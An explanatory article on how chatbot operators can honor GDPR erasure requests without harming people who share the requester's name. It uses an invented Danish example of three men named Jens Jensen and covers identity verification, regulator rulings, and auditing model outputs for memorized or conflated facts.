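# Honoring erasure requests in language models without harming namesakes

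## What an erasure request asks of a language model

An erasure request is a person's demand that an organization delete personal data about them or stop producing it. It is also called a right-to-be-forgotten request, after the right in European law that backs it. For years such requests went mostly to search engines, but people now also send them to the companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots use large language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast body of text to write plausible text. The data is usually found by the requester's name, which other people often share. A crude remedy can stop the chatbot from mentioning these namesakes, or leave it describing them wrongly, even though they made no request.

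In this invented example, three Danish men are named Jens Jensen. The first, the requester, keeps the books for small firms in Aarhus. A local newspaper reported his bankruptcy in 2009, and he has long since settled his debts. A client tells him that a chatbot mentioned the bankruptcy when she asked who Jens Jensen was, so he writes to the company that runs it to have the information removed. The second teaches chemistry at a secondary school in Odense, and parents sometimes look him up. The third is a public official, the planning director of a municipality on Zealand, and the regional press follows his decisions on building permits. Danmarks Statistik's *Fire ud af ti har et efternavn, der ender på SEN* (2024), a release from the national statistics office, counts 2,816 people named Jens Jensen, the most common pairing of first name and surname among men.

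### How a model comes to hold facts about a person

Language models are trained on text, much of it from the web. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) notes that Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, supplied 60% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, an early model. Large developers are generally secretive about the mix of data they use, as Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* points out, so outsiders do not know it for most later models.

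The training program uses the model to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a stretch of text. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers used in the computation, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable, and repeats this for the next token. This training lowers the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over the training text, where wₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gives it. The sum has no terms that represent people or facts about them.

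Suppose the training text includes the 2009 article, with the sentence "Jens Jensen, a bookkeeper from Aarhus, filed for bankruptcy". When training reaches "filed for", it adjusts the weights to make "bankruptcy" slightly more likely to come next. The same weights also affect everything else the model can write about, including Danish towns, accountancy, newspaper style, and the other two men named Jens Jensen. Only the surrounding words (Aarhus, chemistry, building permits) distinguish the three men. The model has no separate record for "Jensen, Jens" that an engineer could look up and delete.

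Language models memorize parts of their training text. Zhang and colleagues, several of them at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, found it easy to get personal data out of a model, and report that it may appear even when nobody has explicitly asked for it. Rakotoarivelo therefore cannot be quite right to say, in an article for CSIRO (Trend, Zhang and Rakotoarivelo, 2023), that language models lack the ability to store specific personal data or documents. Personal data can be recoverable from a model's weights even when there is no known place in them to delete it.

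The model writes an answer the same way, by repeatedly picking a probable next word and adding it to the text. The answer tends to be true if the training text on the subject was plentiful and consistent, but the model usually still writes something fluent when that text was thin. Researchers call the false statements that result hallucinations. On 1 April 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT identical questions about a late professor of medicinal chemistry in two separate conversations. The two answers differed, and both were inaccurate, with errors in the date of his death and in who had written what. A requester who complains of a hallucination may be complaining of a sentence that nobody ever published. In that case, the controller (the organization that decides why and how to process the data, and so must answer the request) will find no source to remove.

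Shared names invite conflation, in which the output attaches one person's facts to another person. For example, a chatbot might report that the planning director Jens Jensen went bankrupt in 2009, when the man who went bankrupt was a bookkeeper with the same name. That error harms the planning director at least as much as the bookkeeper.

### Where an answer gets its facts, and what deletion means there

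The weights are only one source of what a chatbot tells its users. A bare model does not search the internet, and Trend and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this was true of language models generally, but Zhang and colleagues already describe chatbots with web search built in. Chatbot products also accept documents from users, keep notes about a user between conversations, and store the conversations. Information about the bookkeeper's bankruptcy could come from any of these sources.

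| Source | How the bankruptcy gets into an answer | What deletion means |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The training text included the 2009 article | Changing the weights, or training a new model without the article |
| Web search | The chatbot runs a search while answering and retrieves the article | The publisher takes the page down, the search provider stops returning it for the name, or the chatbot's operator excludes it |
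| Attached document | A user uploads a credit report and asks for a summary | Deleting the file, together with any copy or index the system made from it |
| Saved user memory | The system has kept a note in a client's account: "my bookkeeper Jens Jensen once went bankrupt" | Deleting the note |
| Chat logs | The company has stored an old conversation about him, and the chatbot can draw on it | Deleting the stored conversation |

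Outside the model's weights, the requester's data is held in ordinary records. An engineer who finds one can delete it and check that it is gone. Finding the records may be harder, because memories, attachments and logs are stored in other users' accounts. Those users may never have met the requester and may have their own reasons to keep the records.

Erasing data from one place can leave it in another. Zhang and colleagues observe that companies such as OpenAI may collect conversations for future training, and Privacy International warns that a model can later reproduce what its users typed, just as it can reproduce scraped pages. If a company deletes a conversation after training on it, what the model learned from it stays in the weights. Conversely, even if a company removes the information from the weights, the chatbot could still search the web, find the newspaper article, and repeat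 the bankruptcy.

Search does not prevent conflation either. A query for "Jens Jensen" may return pages about all three men, and the model still has to match each sentence to the right one. Zhang and colleagues note that such search tools can cite the wrong source or draw a wrong conclusion from the pages they retrieve.

### The right, and what search engines do about it

The right to be forgotten grew out of a case similar to the bookkeeper's. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, found that a Google search for his name led to 1998 pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia* announcing a property auction to recover social security debts. The matter had been resolved years before he complained. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages, and Google to stop linking to them. Google replied that he should ask the publisher, which had made the information public and could judge whether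 it was lawful.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in May 2014, in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*. The judges reasoned that a search on someone's name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of what the web holds about that person, and so a more or less detailed profile that would have been very hard to put together without the search engine. The search engine's processing therefore affects the person beyond what the publisher does, and Google is responsible for it as a controller in its own right. An authority may order Google to remove the links even if the newspaper leaves the page up. The person's rights usually outweigh the public's interest in finding the page, but there are exceptions, notably when the person plays a role in public life.

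Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, made this a general right to erasure that applies to controllers of every kind. *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national regulators, lists six grounds for a request and five exceptions. The controller must act without undue delay, which Zhang and colleagues say commonly means within a month, with two more months for complex cases. Argentina, India and South Korea recognize similar rights, according to the same paper.

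Search engines comply by delisting, which is much narrower than erasure. The requester lists particular web addresses, and if the search engine agrees, it drops them from the results for searches on the requester's name. The page stays on the publisher's site and, as the EDPB explains, may still come up in the same search engine for other keywords. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* gives the example of an article about one John Smith's trip to Paris. After delisting, the article no longer appears for "john smith" but still appears for "trip to paris". Google applies the removal on all its European domains, and on every domain for users in the requester's country.

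For the bookkeeper, the 2009 article would no longer appear in a search for "jens jensen" but would still appear in searches for bankruptcies in Aarhus. The teacher's school page and the official's press coverage would stay in the results, because the request targeted a web address rather than the name. Delisting can still occasionally affect a namesake. Some pages, such as directories and lists of search results, mention several people of the same name. If Google delists such a page for "jens jensen", a search for that name no longer finds the teacher's entry on it, but still finds his other pages.

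A chatbot generates its answers, so its operator cannot erase someone's data by removing a link from a list. When asked who Jens Jensen is, it writes a paragraph, possibly a different one each time, and no part of that paragraph is stored as a separate item that the operator could remove while leaving the parts about the other two men. The operator also cannot rely on the name to predict when the data will appear. A delisting takes effect when somebody searches for the name, but a model might mention the bankruptcy in reply to a question about bookkeepers in Aarhus. Mix-ups are also harder for users to detect. Search results are separate pages, so a user can work out that they concern different people, whereas a chatbot's answer shows only the result of that sorting, which may be wrong.

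The judges' worry about ready-made profiles applies, if anything, more strongly to a chatbot than to a list of links. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may now be in a similar position to search engines in the ruling, and conclude that the organizations that train them should count as controllers. Delisting could apply largely unchanged only to the chatbot's own web search, because there the operator has links to filter.

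### How many people share a name

The clearest figures come from Denmark's population register, which covers every resident. Danmarks Statistik's *Unik navnekombination ses mest i Hovedstaden* (2019) reports that in January 2019, 39% of the population had a first name and surname combination that nobody else in the country shared, and another 7% shared theirs with exactly one person. The remaining 54% had at least two namesakes each. Counting every name a person has, including middle names, raised the unique share to 79%. But middle names do little to help a chatbot tell namesakes apart if neither the newspaper nor the person asking gives them.

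Name sharing is also very uneven. Danmarks Statistik's *Tre ud af fire i befolkningen har et unikt navn* (2015) reports that among people with a single first name and a surname ending in "-sen", only 16% had a unique name, and 67% shared theirs with more than nine others.

Other countries publish less. For England and Wales, Judd (2000), in *David Jones (Bowie) is top of the pops again*, reported an official count of at least 15,763 men called David Jones, taken from a register of patients. The United States seems to have no current official count of full names, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) tallies first and last names separately. It is safer not to rely on the figure, often repeated by researchers, that 100 million Americans share only 90,000 names, which appears for instance in *The role of named entities in Web People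 Search* (Artiles, Amigó and Gonzalo, 2009). That figure goes back to the 1990 census by way of an earlier paper, and it is unclear whether "names" there means full names.

Census counts are an imperfect guide to how many people a model has to tell apart, because many of those 2,816 Danes will have left hardly any trace in public text. Research on web search is a better guide. For the first Web People Search (WePS) evaluation, Artiles, Gonzalo and Sekine (2007), in *The SemEval-2007 WePS Evaluation*, collected up to 100 top search results for each of 30 names and had annotators sort the pages by the person they described. On average, each name referred to about 46 people. The average was 50 for the ten names from the US census, which the organizers chose because they were fairly common. The counts ranged from 91 people called William Dickson to one called Dekang Lin. A companion set of names,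 many of them rare, averaged 11.

Artiles and colleagues found that this depended much less on how common a name was than on whether it had a famous bearer, since one well-known person can fill the top results. The text that models learn from is probably skewed in the same way. If so, the planning director, who has press coverage, will dominate what a model produces about "Jens Jensen", and the teacher and the bookkeeper are more likely to be harmed if the model confuses people with that name. Human readers could not always tell people apart either. The annotators set aside about 15 pages per name, some because the name was missing and others because the page had too little information to identify the person.

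After ChatGPT refused to produce the name "David Mayer", perhaps because of an erasure request, the information-law blogger Jon Baines argued in *Could the right to erasure in data protection law break AI?* that the words "Jon Baines" are not his personal data, because on their own they do not relate to him. A company that suppressed them at his request would also suppress mentions of a Jon Baines who runs a travel company and another who works as an ocean specialist. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper is entitled to ask the company to stop its model from mentioning his bankruptcy, but not to ask it to suppress the name "Jens Jensen" itself.

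## Verifying who is asking and which person is meant

Before the company that runs the chatbot can decide how to respond to the bookkeeper's letter, it needs to know whether the letter really comes from Jens Jensen the bookkeeper, and which of the chatbot's statements about people named Jens Jensen are about him. The EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a summary of the board's guidelines on requests for a copy of one's data, uses "authentication" for confirming who the requester is and "identification" for finding the data that refer to that person.

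When a customer logs in to an online shop, she shows both who she is and which orders are hers, because the shop filed them under her account. The bookkeeper has no such account. The company trained its model on a newspaper article about a man it had never dealt with. Cormack (2022), in *Comments on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights*, raised this difficulty with the EDPB and gave search engines as an example of controllers that have had no previous contact with the people whose data they hold.

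A passport only authenticates the requester, by showing that he is named Jens Jensen and was born on a certain day. The teacher and the planning director could each send a genuine passport in that name, and the 2009 article gives no date of birth to check against. A clerk who sees the passport and marks the request "identity verified" therefore still does not know whether the requester is the Jensen who went bankrupt.

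### Articles 11 and 12(6)

The GDPR treats identification and authentication separately. Under Article 11, which covers identification, a controller that does not need to know whom its data are about does not have to collect or keep extra information just to answer requests. If it can demonstrate that it cannot identify the requester, it may decline to erase, and must tell the requester so where possible. The requester can then supply additional information that makes identification possible. Under Article 12(6), which covers authentication, a controller with "reasonable doubts" about a requester's identity may ask for the additional information it needs to confirm it.

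CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, applies these rules to training data and to models. CNIL accepts that AI developers often don't need to identify the people in their training data, so many can invoke Article 11. They must then let requesters supply the missing details in any useful form, such as a username or an image. CNIL recommends that controllers state in advance which details would help, for example when several people share a name. Controllers may use these details only to handle the request. A language model developer can also ask for prompts that the requester believes show the model has memorized their data. A developer that scraped the web can ask for the addresses of the pages concerned.

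CNIL's guidance on training data lets a controller ask for a supporting document only if it reasonably doubts that the data belong to the applicant, whereas Article 12(6) concerns doubts about the applicant's identity. CNIL's wording suits shared names better. A company may be sure that a man named Jens Jensen sent the request but unsure whether he is the Jens Jensen who went bankrupt. His passport would not remove that doubt, but a letter from the bankruptcy court probably would.

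### What OpenAI asks for

People can ask OpenAI to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers whether or not they have an account. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, they must supply the personal details that appear in the answers, links to the chats where they appear, detailed reasons for removal, proof of identity and a contact email address. OpenAI also advises them to include any web addresses that ChatGPT cited.

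The chat links help most with identification because they show the sentences the requester objects to and any context the chatbot gave. The bookkeeper may have trouble providing one, since the conversation is in the account of the client who asked about him. He must either get a link from her or ask the chatbot himself and hope for a similar answer.

OpenAI asks requesters to say whether the data is a name, an email address, a phone number or a web address, so that its staff can find it quickly. An email address usually belongs to one person, but thousands of people are named Jens Jensen. None of the listed fields is for details that distinguish the requester from his namesakes. He can include them in his reasons for the request, but only if he thinks to do so. OpenAI could follow CNIL's advice with almost no extra effort by also asking what distinguishes him from other people with his name.

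### Demanding identity documents from everyone

OpenAI tells all requesters that it will require a government-issued ID or alternative proof of identity. Article 12(6) of the GDPR, however, allows a controller to ask for more information only where it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity. A general policy of asking for additional identity information may therefore breach the GDPR, according to Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests*.

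The publisher DPG Media demanded a copy of an identity document for every access or erasure request made outside its customer login, and would not process the request without one. The Dutch regulator fined it €525,000. At first instance, the Amsterdam Court (2023) agreed that DPG had breached Article 12(2) of the GDPR, which requires controllers to facilitate requests, because the data was not always sensitive and DPG could have verified at least some requesters by less intrusive means, such as email. The court still annulled the fine, partly because the GDPR was new at the time and the regulator had kept DPG waiting for an answer when DPG asked whether it could keep the policy.

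Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been stricter with the rental platform Airbnb. In its September 2022 decision, *Inquiry into Airbnb Ireland UC*, the commission found that Airbnb had collected more data than necessary by demanding photo ID for an erasure request when less intrusive checks were available. It reached the same finding about another customer in July 2023. In January 2024, it reprimanded Airbnb for demanding ID from a man who had abandoned his registration halfway and wanted his details deleted. Airbnb has since stopped asking for ID in erasure cases.

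These rulings do not fully settle the matter for chatbots. DPG and Airbnb had dealt with the requesters before and could often check them against an account or an email address. A chatbot's operator usually has neither for a person it knows only from scraped text, so it could argue that a letter from a stranger always leaves reasonable doubt. It could add that the Amsterdam judges did not consider asking for a copy of an identity document unreasonable in itself and expected stronger safeguards for more sensitive data. Irish Legal News' *Pinsent Masons* reports that the Irish regulator accepted a demand for photo ID in another Airbnb case, although Airbnb made that demand to vet a host rather than to handle a privacy request.

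The argument justifies asking a stranger for some confirmation, but it is a weaker reason to ask for a passport, since the operator has nothing on file to compare it with. Under a policy closer to Article 12(6), the operator would first try to contact the person using details that don't come from the letter, such as the email address on his firm's website, and would ask for documents only if that failed.

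### How impostors got through

Since 2019, several research groups have posed as other people, with their consent, to see whether companies would hand over personal data. In *GDPArrrrr*, Pavur and Knerr (2019) sent access requests in Knerr's name to about 150 organizations. Pavur played the attacker, starting with only Knerr's name, a few email addresses and phone numbers, and a fake Gmail account. His letter offered to prove identity only through a "secure, online portal", which he expected many organizations to lack.

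About a quarter of the organizations that held data on Knerr sent it without checking who was asking. Inside Privacy's *New research exposes perils of bogus access requests under GDPR* reported the result as 24% of the companies surveyed, but only slightly more than half of them held any data on her, so the number is closer to 20 organizations than 36. Another 15% asked for something that Pavur and Knerr thought was easy to forge or steal, and about 40% asked for proof that the attacker couldn't provide, most often a login or an email from the registered address. Some organizations relaxed their demands under pressure. A British rail operator asked for a copy of a passport but accepted a postmarked envelope instead. One company sent old passwords that still worked on at least ten of Knerr's accounts.

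Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR*, tested what identity documents organizations would accept. Of the 326 organizations they approached, 33 wanted a copy of an ID. The researchers sent 25 of these a blurred image of a genuine ID with everything but the name and date of birth blacked out. Twenty-one accepted it, and the other four accepted a blurred copy without the blacking out. The team did not forge anything, but a competent forgery would have looked better than these images. Some of the organizations that demanded an ID held no information about the requester's identity, so it was unclear what they could learn from it. A chatbot's operator would often have no such information either.

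The same team wrote from look-alike email addresses to 51 organizations that seemed to rely on the sender's address alone, and 19 sent the data.

Telling organizations about the problem did not reliably fix it. In *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR ‘Right Of Access’ Policies*, Di Martino, Meers and colleagues (2022) retested organizations that some of the researchers had tested in 2019 and then advised on better checks. This time they sent registered letters with a doctored copy of an ID card. They obtained data from 17 of 40 organizations, compared with 15 of 41 two years earlier, and eight organizations failed both times. One large company said it still required a copy of an ID card although it could not check whether the copy was authentic.

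Di Martino and colleagues conclude that a photocopied ID is a weak check. They recommend a login if the person has an account, then a code sent to an email address or phone number the organization already knows is the person's, and failing that, questions about data that only the real person is likely to know. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (Lauradoux, 2022) considers an impostor with a government's resources, who can forge official documents or reuse copies of real ones. Lauradoux suggests combining several kinds of proof or requiring proof that a live person is present.

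### When the fraud aims at erasure

None of these researchers tried to get data deleted, so their figures do not show how often a fraudulent erasure request would succeed. Some organizations deleted data anyway. In Pavur and Knerr's experiment, 3% misread the access request as a removal request and closed Knerr's account without further checks. One organization answered Bufalieri and colleagues' look-alike email by deleting the real user's account, and another erased a subject's data after a dispute with Di Martino and colleagues over a lost letter. Though few, these cases suggest that staff may see deletion as the cautious response to a doubtful request.

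Checking identity less carefully for erasure requests than for access requests is often a mistake. An impostor who wants data must get the company to send it somewhere, so the company can stop him and alert the real person by replying to the address it has on file. An impostor who wants erasure doesn't need to receive anything. If a bookkeeper in Aarhus wrote in the name of a competitor, Jensen, and persuaded the company to keep Jensen out of its answers, Jensen would receive no notice and might never learn why new clients had stopped finding him. A property developer could do the same to a local blogger who criticizes his projects. Readers who wanted to know about those projects would also lose out, and would have no way of noticing.

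When people share a name, a fraudulent erasure request may not require an impostor. Suppose a planning director and a teacher are both named Jens Jensen. The director wants an embarrassing story about a building permit to disappear, so he sends his own passport and complains that the chatbot has confused him with another Jens Jensen. Or the teacher, tired of parents asking him about building permits, asks the company to stop connecting the name "Jens Jensen" with permits. He may be sincere, and if the chatbot does attribute the permits to him, he has a good complaint, but granting his request as written would remove true information about the director. Both men would pass any identity check, so the company can only catch the mistake by comparing the request with the articles.

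A company can limit the damage from a forged request by keeping its remedies narrow. If it suppresses only the 2009 bankruptcy of an Aarhus bookkeeper, a forged request hides one old fact from the public, but if it blocks the bookkeeper's name, the request affects all 2,816 Danes who have that name. The company should therefore ask for stronger proof when the requested remedy is broader. This fits the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2022), a consultation draft in which the board said that demands for additional information must be proportionate to the type of data and the damage that could occur.

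Article 12(5) lets controllers refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but they must be able to demonstrate that a request is either, and the EDPB reads the phrase narrowly. Clumsy or inflated wording is poor evidence of bad faith, particularly now that many people have a chatbot write their letters. Judge-Raza and Parsons (2026), in *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests*, describe guidance that the UK regulator issued in November 2026 on AI-drafted access requests. Under that guidance, a request drafted with AI is as valid as any other, and an organization needs objective grounds to refuse one as unfounded or excessive, such as repeated requests from the same person or a clear intent to harass the organization. Judge-Raza and Parsons advise organizations to keep checking identity and authority.

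### Representatives and California's rules

Lawyers, relatives and reputation-management firms may write on a requester's behalf. OpenAI accepts requests from legally authorized representatives and may ask for documents that confirm their authority. A lawyer's ID doesn't verify the client, so the company needs evidence that the client gave the instruction, and it still has to work out which Jens Jensen the client is. It can confirm the instruction by sending the client a short message at an independently published address.

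California's privacy regulations let a business ask an authorized agent for the consumer's signed permission, and ask the consumer to verify their identity or confirm the permission directly. For requesters without an account, the regulations set two levels of certainty about identity. A business can reach the lower level by matching two pieces of information from the requester with reliable information it already holds. The higher level requires three matches and a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. The level needed for a deletion request depends on how sensitive the data is and how much an unauthorized deletion would harm the consumer. For example, deleting family photographs may require the higher level, and deleting browsing history the lower.

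Matching works badly for a model trained on public text. The company may know from the 2009 article that Jensen was a bookkeeper, lived in Aarhus and went bankrupt, but an impostor can read the same article. The regulations also require companies to weigh harm to the consumer but not harm to a namesake.

### The bookkeeper's intake

Jensen's letter gives his name, occupation and town, and describes what his client saw. The table shows what the company could reasonably do with these and other details.

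| Detail | What it adds | Ask for it? | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name as the chatbot gives it | Narrows the search to people with that name | Yes | While the remedy is in force |
| Occupation and town, now and in 2009 | Separates him from the teacher in Odense and the planning director on Zealand | Yes | While the remedy is in force |
| Newspaper and date, or the article's web address | Ties the request to one text | Yes, if he has it | While the remedy is in force |
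| Prompt and answer, or a chat link | Shows the statement he objects to | Yes | While the company needs it for testing |
| Reply to a code sent to his firm's published address | Shows that he controls the address | If there is doubt about who wrote | Only the result and the date |
| Court letter about the bankruptcy | Connects him with the event | If there is doubt that the article is about him | Until the company has decided the request |
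| Redacted copy of an ID | Weak evidence of his name | As a last resort | Only the fact and date of submission |
| Personal identification number, photograph, bank details | Nothing the company can compare | No | Delete at once if he sends them |

Occupation and town are enough to separate these three men. If a second bookkeeper named Jens Jensen worked in Aarhus, the company would also need the article or the court letter. The requester's year of birth would help only if the article or the chatbot's answer mentioned his age. He does not have to list his namesakes, though it helps if he knows of any. The company should look for them itself before it chooses a remedy.

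The limits on keeping ID copies follow the Data Protection Commission's June 2023 decision, *Inquiry concerning Airbnb Ireland UC*. Airbnb had kept a host's identity documents after verifying him, along with redacted and outdated copies it had rejected. The regulator ordered Airbnb to delete them all and allowed it to keep only a record that he had submitted documents and when.

The company cannot treat the distinguishing details the same way. If it deletes "bookkeeper, Aarhus, bankruptcy in 2009" after answering the letter, it will have only the name to act on, and any filter it builds will affect all three men. It therefore has to store a short description of Jensen, including the fact he wants forgotten, for as long as it suppresses that fact. It should keep that description separate from the identity check, restrict who can read it, and use it for nothing else.

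## Finding out what the system says about the requester

The bookkeeper's client saw only one answer, in her own account. Before the company decides on the bookkeeper's request, it needs to know how often the chatbot mentions the bankruptcy, which questions bring it up, and where that information comes from. It also needs to know whether the chatbot ever attributes the bankruptcy to the teacher or the planning director. CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI set up an internal procedure for such checks, using carefully selected prompts to query the model.

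Searching the training data cannot replace questioning the model. In *Models in the dark*, a survey of the obstacles to erasing and correcting data in models, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may not memorize parts of its training data and may produce statements that appear nowhere in it. The training data is still useful for writing the questions. CNIL suggests that a developer who has kept the data first search it for the person, then check whether the model has memorized what the data contains about them.

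### Asking the questions

The company can start with the client's question, "Who is Jens Jensen?", and reword it in several ways, because small changes in wording can change the answer. It can then add details from the letter ("Jens Jensen, the bookkeeper in Aarhus") and ask questions that omit his name ("Which bookkeepers in Aarhus have gone bankrupt?"). CNIL also mentions asking the model to complete part of a published text about the person, which here would be the 2009 article. The company should also ask about the teacher and the director, since questions about the bookkeeper alone may not reveal that the chatbot describes the director as bankrupt.

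A question such as "Did Jens Jensen go bankrupt in 2009?" makes the system more likely to say yes, whichever Jensen the user has in mind. Users do ask such questions, so the company should test them, but it should count the answers separately.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so staff should ask each question many times, each time in a new conversation and from an account with no saved memory. If the bankruptcy appears in an answer with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a statement appears in 5% of answers, 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Even if a statement appears in none of 100 runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

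A requester who queries the model himself has even less basis for concluding that it holds nothing about him. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that people with only outside access may wrongly conclude that a model does not store their data. If a controller finds nothing but cannot rule out memorization, CNIL recommends telling the requester so. If the controller does find his data and he has asked for a copy, it should give him the results in an understandable form, with examples of the outputs.

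### Telling the weights from web search

CNIL warns that people may believe a model contains data about them when the data came from another part of the system, such as a web search or a collection of documents that the system consults before answering (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Where the data came from can affect who has to act. If a bank has connected its own customer files to a chatbot, a person who wants something removed from those files has to write to the bank.

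The company should therefore run every question both with and without web search. If the bankruptcy appears when search is off, and the account has no memory or attached documents, it almost certainly comes from the weights. If it appears only when search is on, it probably comes from the search, but the model may have found a page about Jensen's firm and added the bankruptcy from its weights. Staff can save the retrieved pages and check whether any mention the bankruptcy. The company's logs may show whether the client's original conversation involved a search.

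Outsiders usually have to rely on the links in the answer. A link is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved a page, but weaker evidence that a particular sentence came from it.

Testing only with search on can also hide what is in the weights. The model may find the bankruptcy on the newspaper's website every time, so the company may exclude the article from its search before anyone notices that the model can produce the same fact without it.

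### Working out whose facts they are

Staff should split each answer into separate statements and record, for each one, who the answer describes and who the statement is true of.

If a statement is true of the requester, he may be entitled to have it erased or suppressed. If it is true of a namesake, it should stay available in answers about that namesake, and the company only has to stop the chatbot from attaching it to the requester. If it is true of nobody, there is no source to take down and no training example to put in a forget set (the examples an unlearning method is told to remove), so the company has to stop or correct the output itself. This was the case for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who complained that ChatGPT had invented a murder conviction for him.

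Jeffery Battle's complaint against Microsoft concerned facts about a namesake. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* describes him as an Air Force veteran who found that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle. The other man was a member of the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the 11 September 2001 attacks. In Technology Policy Institute's podcast episode *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh explained that Bing's AI summary introduced the veteran as an aerospace expert and adjunct professor, then used the words "Battle, however" to introduce the other man's conviction.

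According to the complaint, as the law firm BCLP quotes it, the summary linked to the Wikipedia page of Jeffrey Leon Battle, which suggests that the system found the conviction through web search. Deleting the conviction from the model's weights might therefore have left the summary unchanged, and would have removed a true fact about Jeffrey.

Battle sued in July 2023 without a lawyer, seeking money and the removal of the false information from Bing. In October 2024, the US District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration and stayed the case until the arbitration ends (*Battle v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2024). Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms when he opened an account in 2003, and according to Microsoft, he clicked to acknowledge an update in October 2023, after he sued. The court did not decide whether Microsoft had defamed him, and BCLP comments that the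 outcome may never become known.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of a similar error. Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him* reports that the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled his 19 December 2025 performance after seeing a Google AI Overview, a generated summary that often appears above search results. The summary falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac said the information came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The First Nation later apologized.

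A Google spokesperson told Global News that AI Overviews change frequently and that Google uses cases where they misinterpret web content to improve its systems. A requester who saves only the question may therefore be unable to reproduce the answer later, so it helps to save the answer too.

MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. In the lawsuit, which the radio station CKOM quotes, he argued that Google should not be less liable just because software had published the statements. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that he ended the suit on 29 July 2026. His notice ending the suit gave no reasons, and no court had tested his claims.

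Battle's namesake spelled his first name differently, and MacIsaac's namesake apparently shared only his surname. An audit that looks only for people called exactly "Jens Jensen" could miss similar errors, so staff should also look for other spellings and for people with the same surname in the same region or trade.

Sorting hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so the company may want to use a language model. But models sometimes fail to recognize people's names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names, each one letter away from the name of something else, such as a place, an organization or a mineral. The models recognized 20–40% fewer of these as people's names than they did common first names. A sorting model might mistake the Brazilian name Albanir for Albania and leave a statement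 about someone with that name out of the count. Jensen is unlikely to cause that mistake, but deciding which of three Jensens a sentence concerns is a harder task, which the study did not test. Staff should check a good sample of the sorting by hand.

### The bookkeeper's audit

Suppose the company chooses five questions: the client's original one, two versions with details about the bookkeeper, the question about bankrupt bookkeepers in Aarhus, and one about the planning director. It asks each question 100 times with search off and 100 times with search on, for 500 answers per setting. The table shows how many answers contain each statement, using invented numbers.

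| Statement in the answer | True of | Search off | Search on | What the company should do |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| The bookkeeper went bankrupt in 2009 | The requester | 12 | 210 | Decide whether to grant the request |
| The bookkeeper works for small firms in Aarhus | The requester | 31 | 260 | Leave it, since he has not objected to it |
| The planning director handles building permits | The director | 140 | 190 | Leave it |
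| The bookkeeper teaches chemistry | The teacher | 6 | 3 | Stop the conflation |
| The planning director went bankrupt in 2009 | The requester | 9 | 38 | Stop the conflation |
| The bookkeeper has a conviction for fraud | Nobody, as far as staff can find | 4 | 0 | Stop or correct the output |

Most mentions of the bookkeeper's bankruptcy depend on search, so excluding the 2009 article would probably remove most of them, but it would not affect the 12 answers that came from the weights. Suppose nine of those 12 were answers to the question about bankrupt bookkeepers, which doesn't contain his name. A filter that checked users' questions for "Jens Jensen" would miss all nine. If staff had asked each question only ten times with search off, they would have had nearly a 30% chance of seeing no mention of the bankruptcy and wrongly concluding that the model couldn't produce it from its weights.

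The director has not complained and may not know that the chatbot sometimes calls him a bankrupt. A remedy that hides the bankruptcy only in answers about the bookkeeper would leave these 47 answers unchanged, because they appear to be about the director. The company now knows of the error and should correct it without waiting for him to write, since the GDPR's accuracy principle protects him too.

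Staff should check the fraud conviction for a source before deciding that it is true of nobody, since one of the many other people named Jens Jensen may have such a conviction. If they find no source, "no source found" is a more accurate label than "invented". They should keep the questions and counts so that they can repeat the audit after applying a remedy.

The audit also produces a file of statements, some false and damaging, about people who never contacted the company. Grasshoff and colleagues doubt how far the law can require such audits, because querying a model for one person's data can expose other people's. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller does not have to process extra information solely to identify someone, but they read the article as forbidding it. They also warn that controllers could evade requests by citing the difficulty of identifying people in a model. The better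 response is to limit the audit to what the request requires, restrict access to the file, and delete the namesakes' details once the company no longer needs them for testing.

### WikiMem: measuring what a model has memorized

Asking the same question repeatedly is an inefficient way to find rare outputs. A statement that appears once in a thousand answers would take about 3,000 runs to detect reliably. The company that runs the model can instead read the probabilities the model assigns to words. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) uses these probabilities to estimate whether a model has memorized a particular fact about a particular person.

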